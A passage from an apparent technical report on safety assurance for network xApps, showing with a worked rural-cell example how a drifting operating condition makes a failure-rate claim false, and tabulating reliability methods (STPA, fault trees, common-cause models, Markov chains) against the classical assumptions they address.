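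In the drifting farmland cell, the share of nights with phones only at the edge rose from 2 to 8 per cent over a year, and the xApp gave the wrong command on one in ten of those nights. If the operator's assurance case claims no more than one wrong command in 300 nights, the claim is true at first but becomes false after 81 days, when the share passes 3.3 per cent. By then the xApp has only about a one-in-five chance of having given even one wrong command, so waiting for failures would not reveal the problem.

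Pooling data across cells makes changes easier to detect, especially changes in conditions. Across 100 similar cells, nights with phones only at the edge would rise from 60 to 100 a month, which is easy to detect. Wrong commands would rise from six to ten, which could easily be chance, and somebody would have to recognise each one as wrong. Every month, an operator could put the new share of nights with phones only at the edge into the failure-rate formula and withdraw the xApp from cells where the promise no longer holds.

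The update depends on the accuracy of its model. It corrects for more nights at the edge, but not for a change in the one-in-ten figure, which comes from testing. The calculation would also leave out any new kind of night not included in the model.

### Matching methods to assumptions

| Classical assumption that fails | Method that addresses it | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Failures sit in components | STPA to find unsafe actions, then a fault tree with a monitor and fallback | Rate of unsafe actions in each kind of cell, the monitor's misses and false alarms, and the fallback's failures |
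| Failure rates are stable | Assurance updated during operation | Logs of conditions and software versions, and test results for each condition |
| Failures are independent | Common-cause models, and a monitor with its own source of information | Cases in which the controller and monitor, or several controllers, fail on the same inputs |
| The structure is fixed and has no loops | Dynamic flowgraphs or cell-to-cell mapping for one controller, and rechecked assumptions for several | A simulator with realistic delays, and a record of what each controller reads and changes |
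| The listed states are enough to predict what follows | Dynamic fault trees or component Markov chains for the order of faults, and chains that include loads, queues and retries | Failure and repair rates, arrival rates, timeouts and the controller's stored values |
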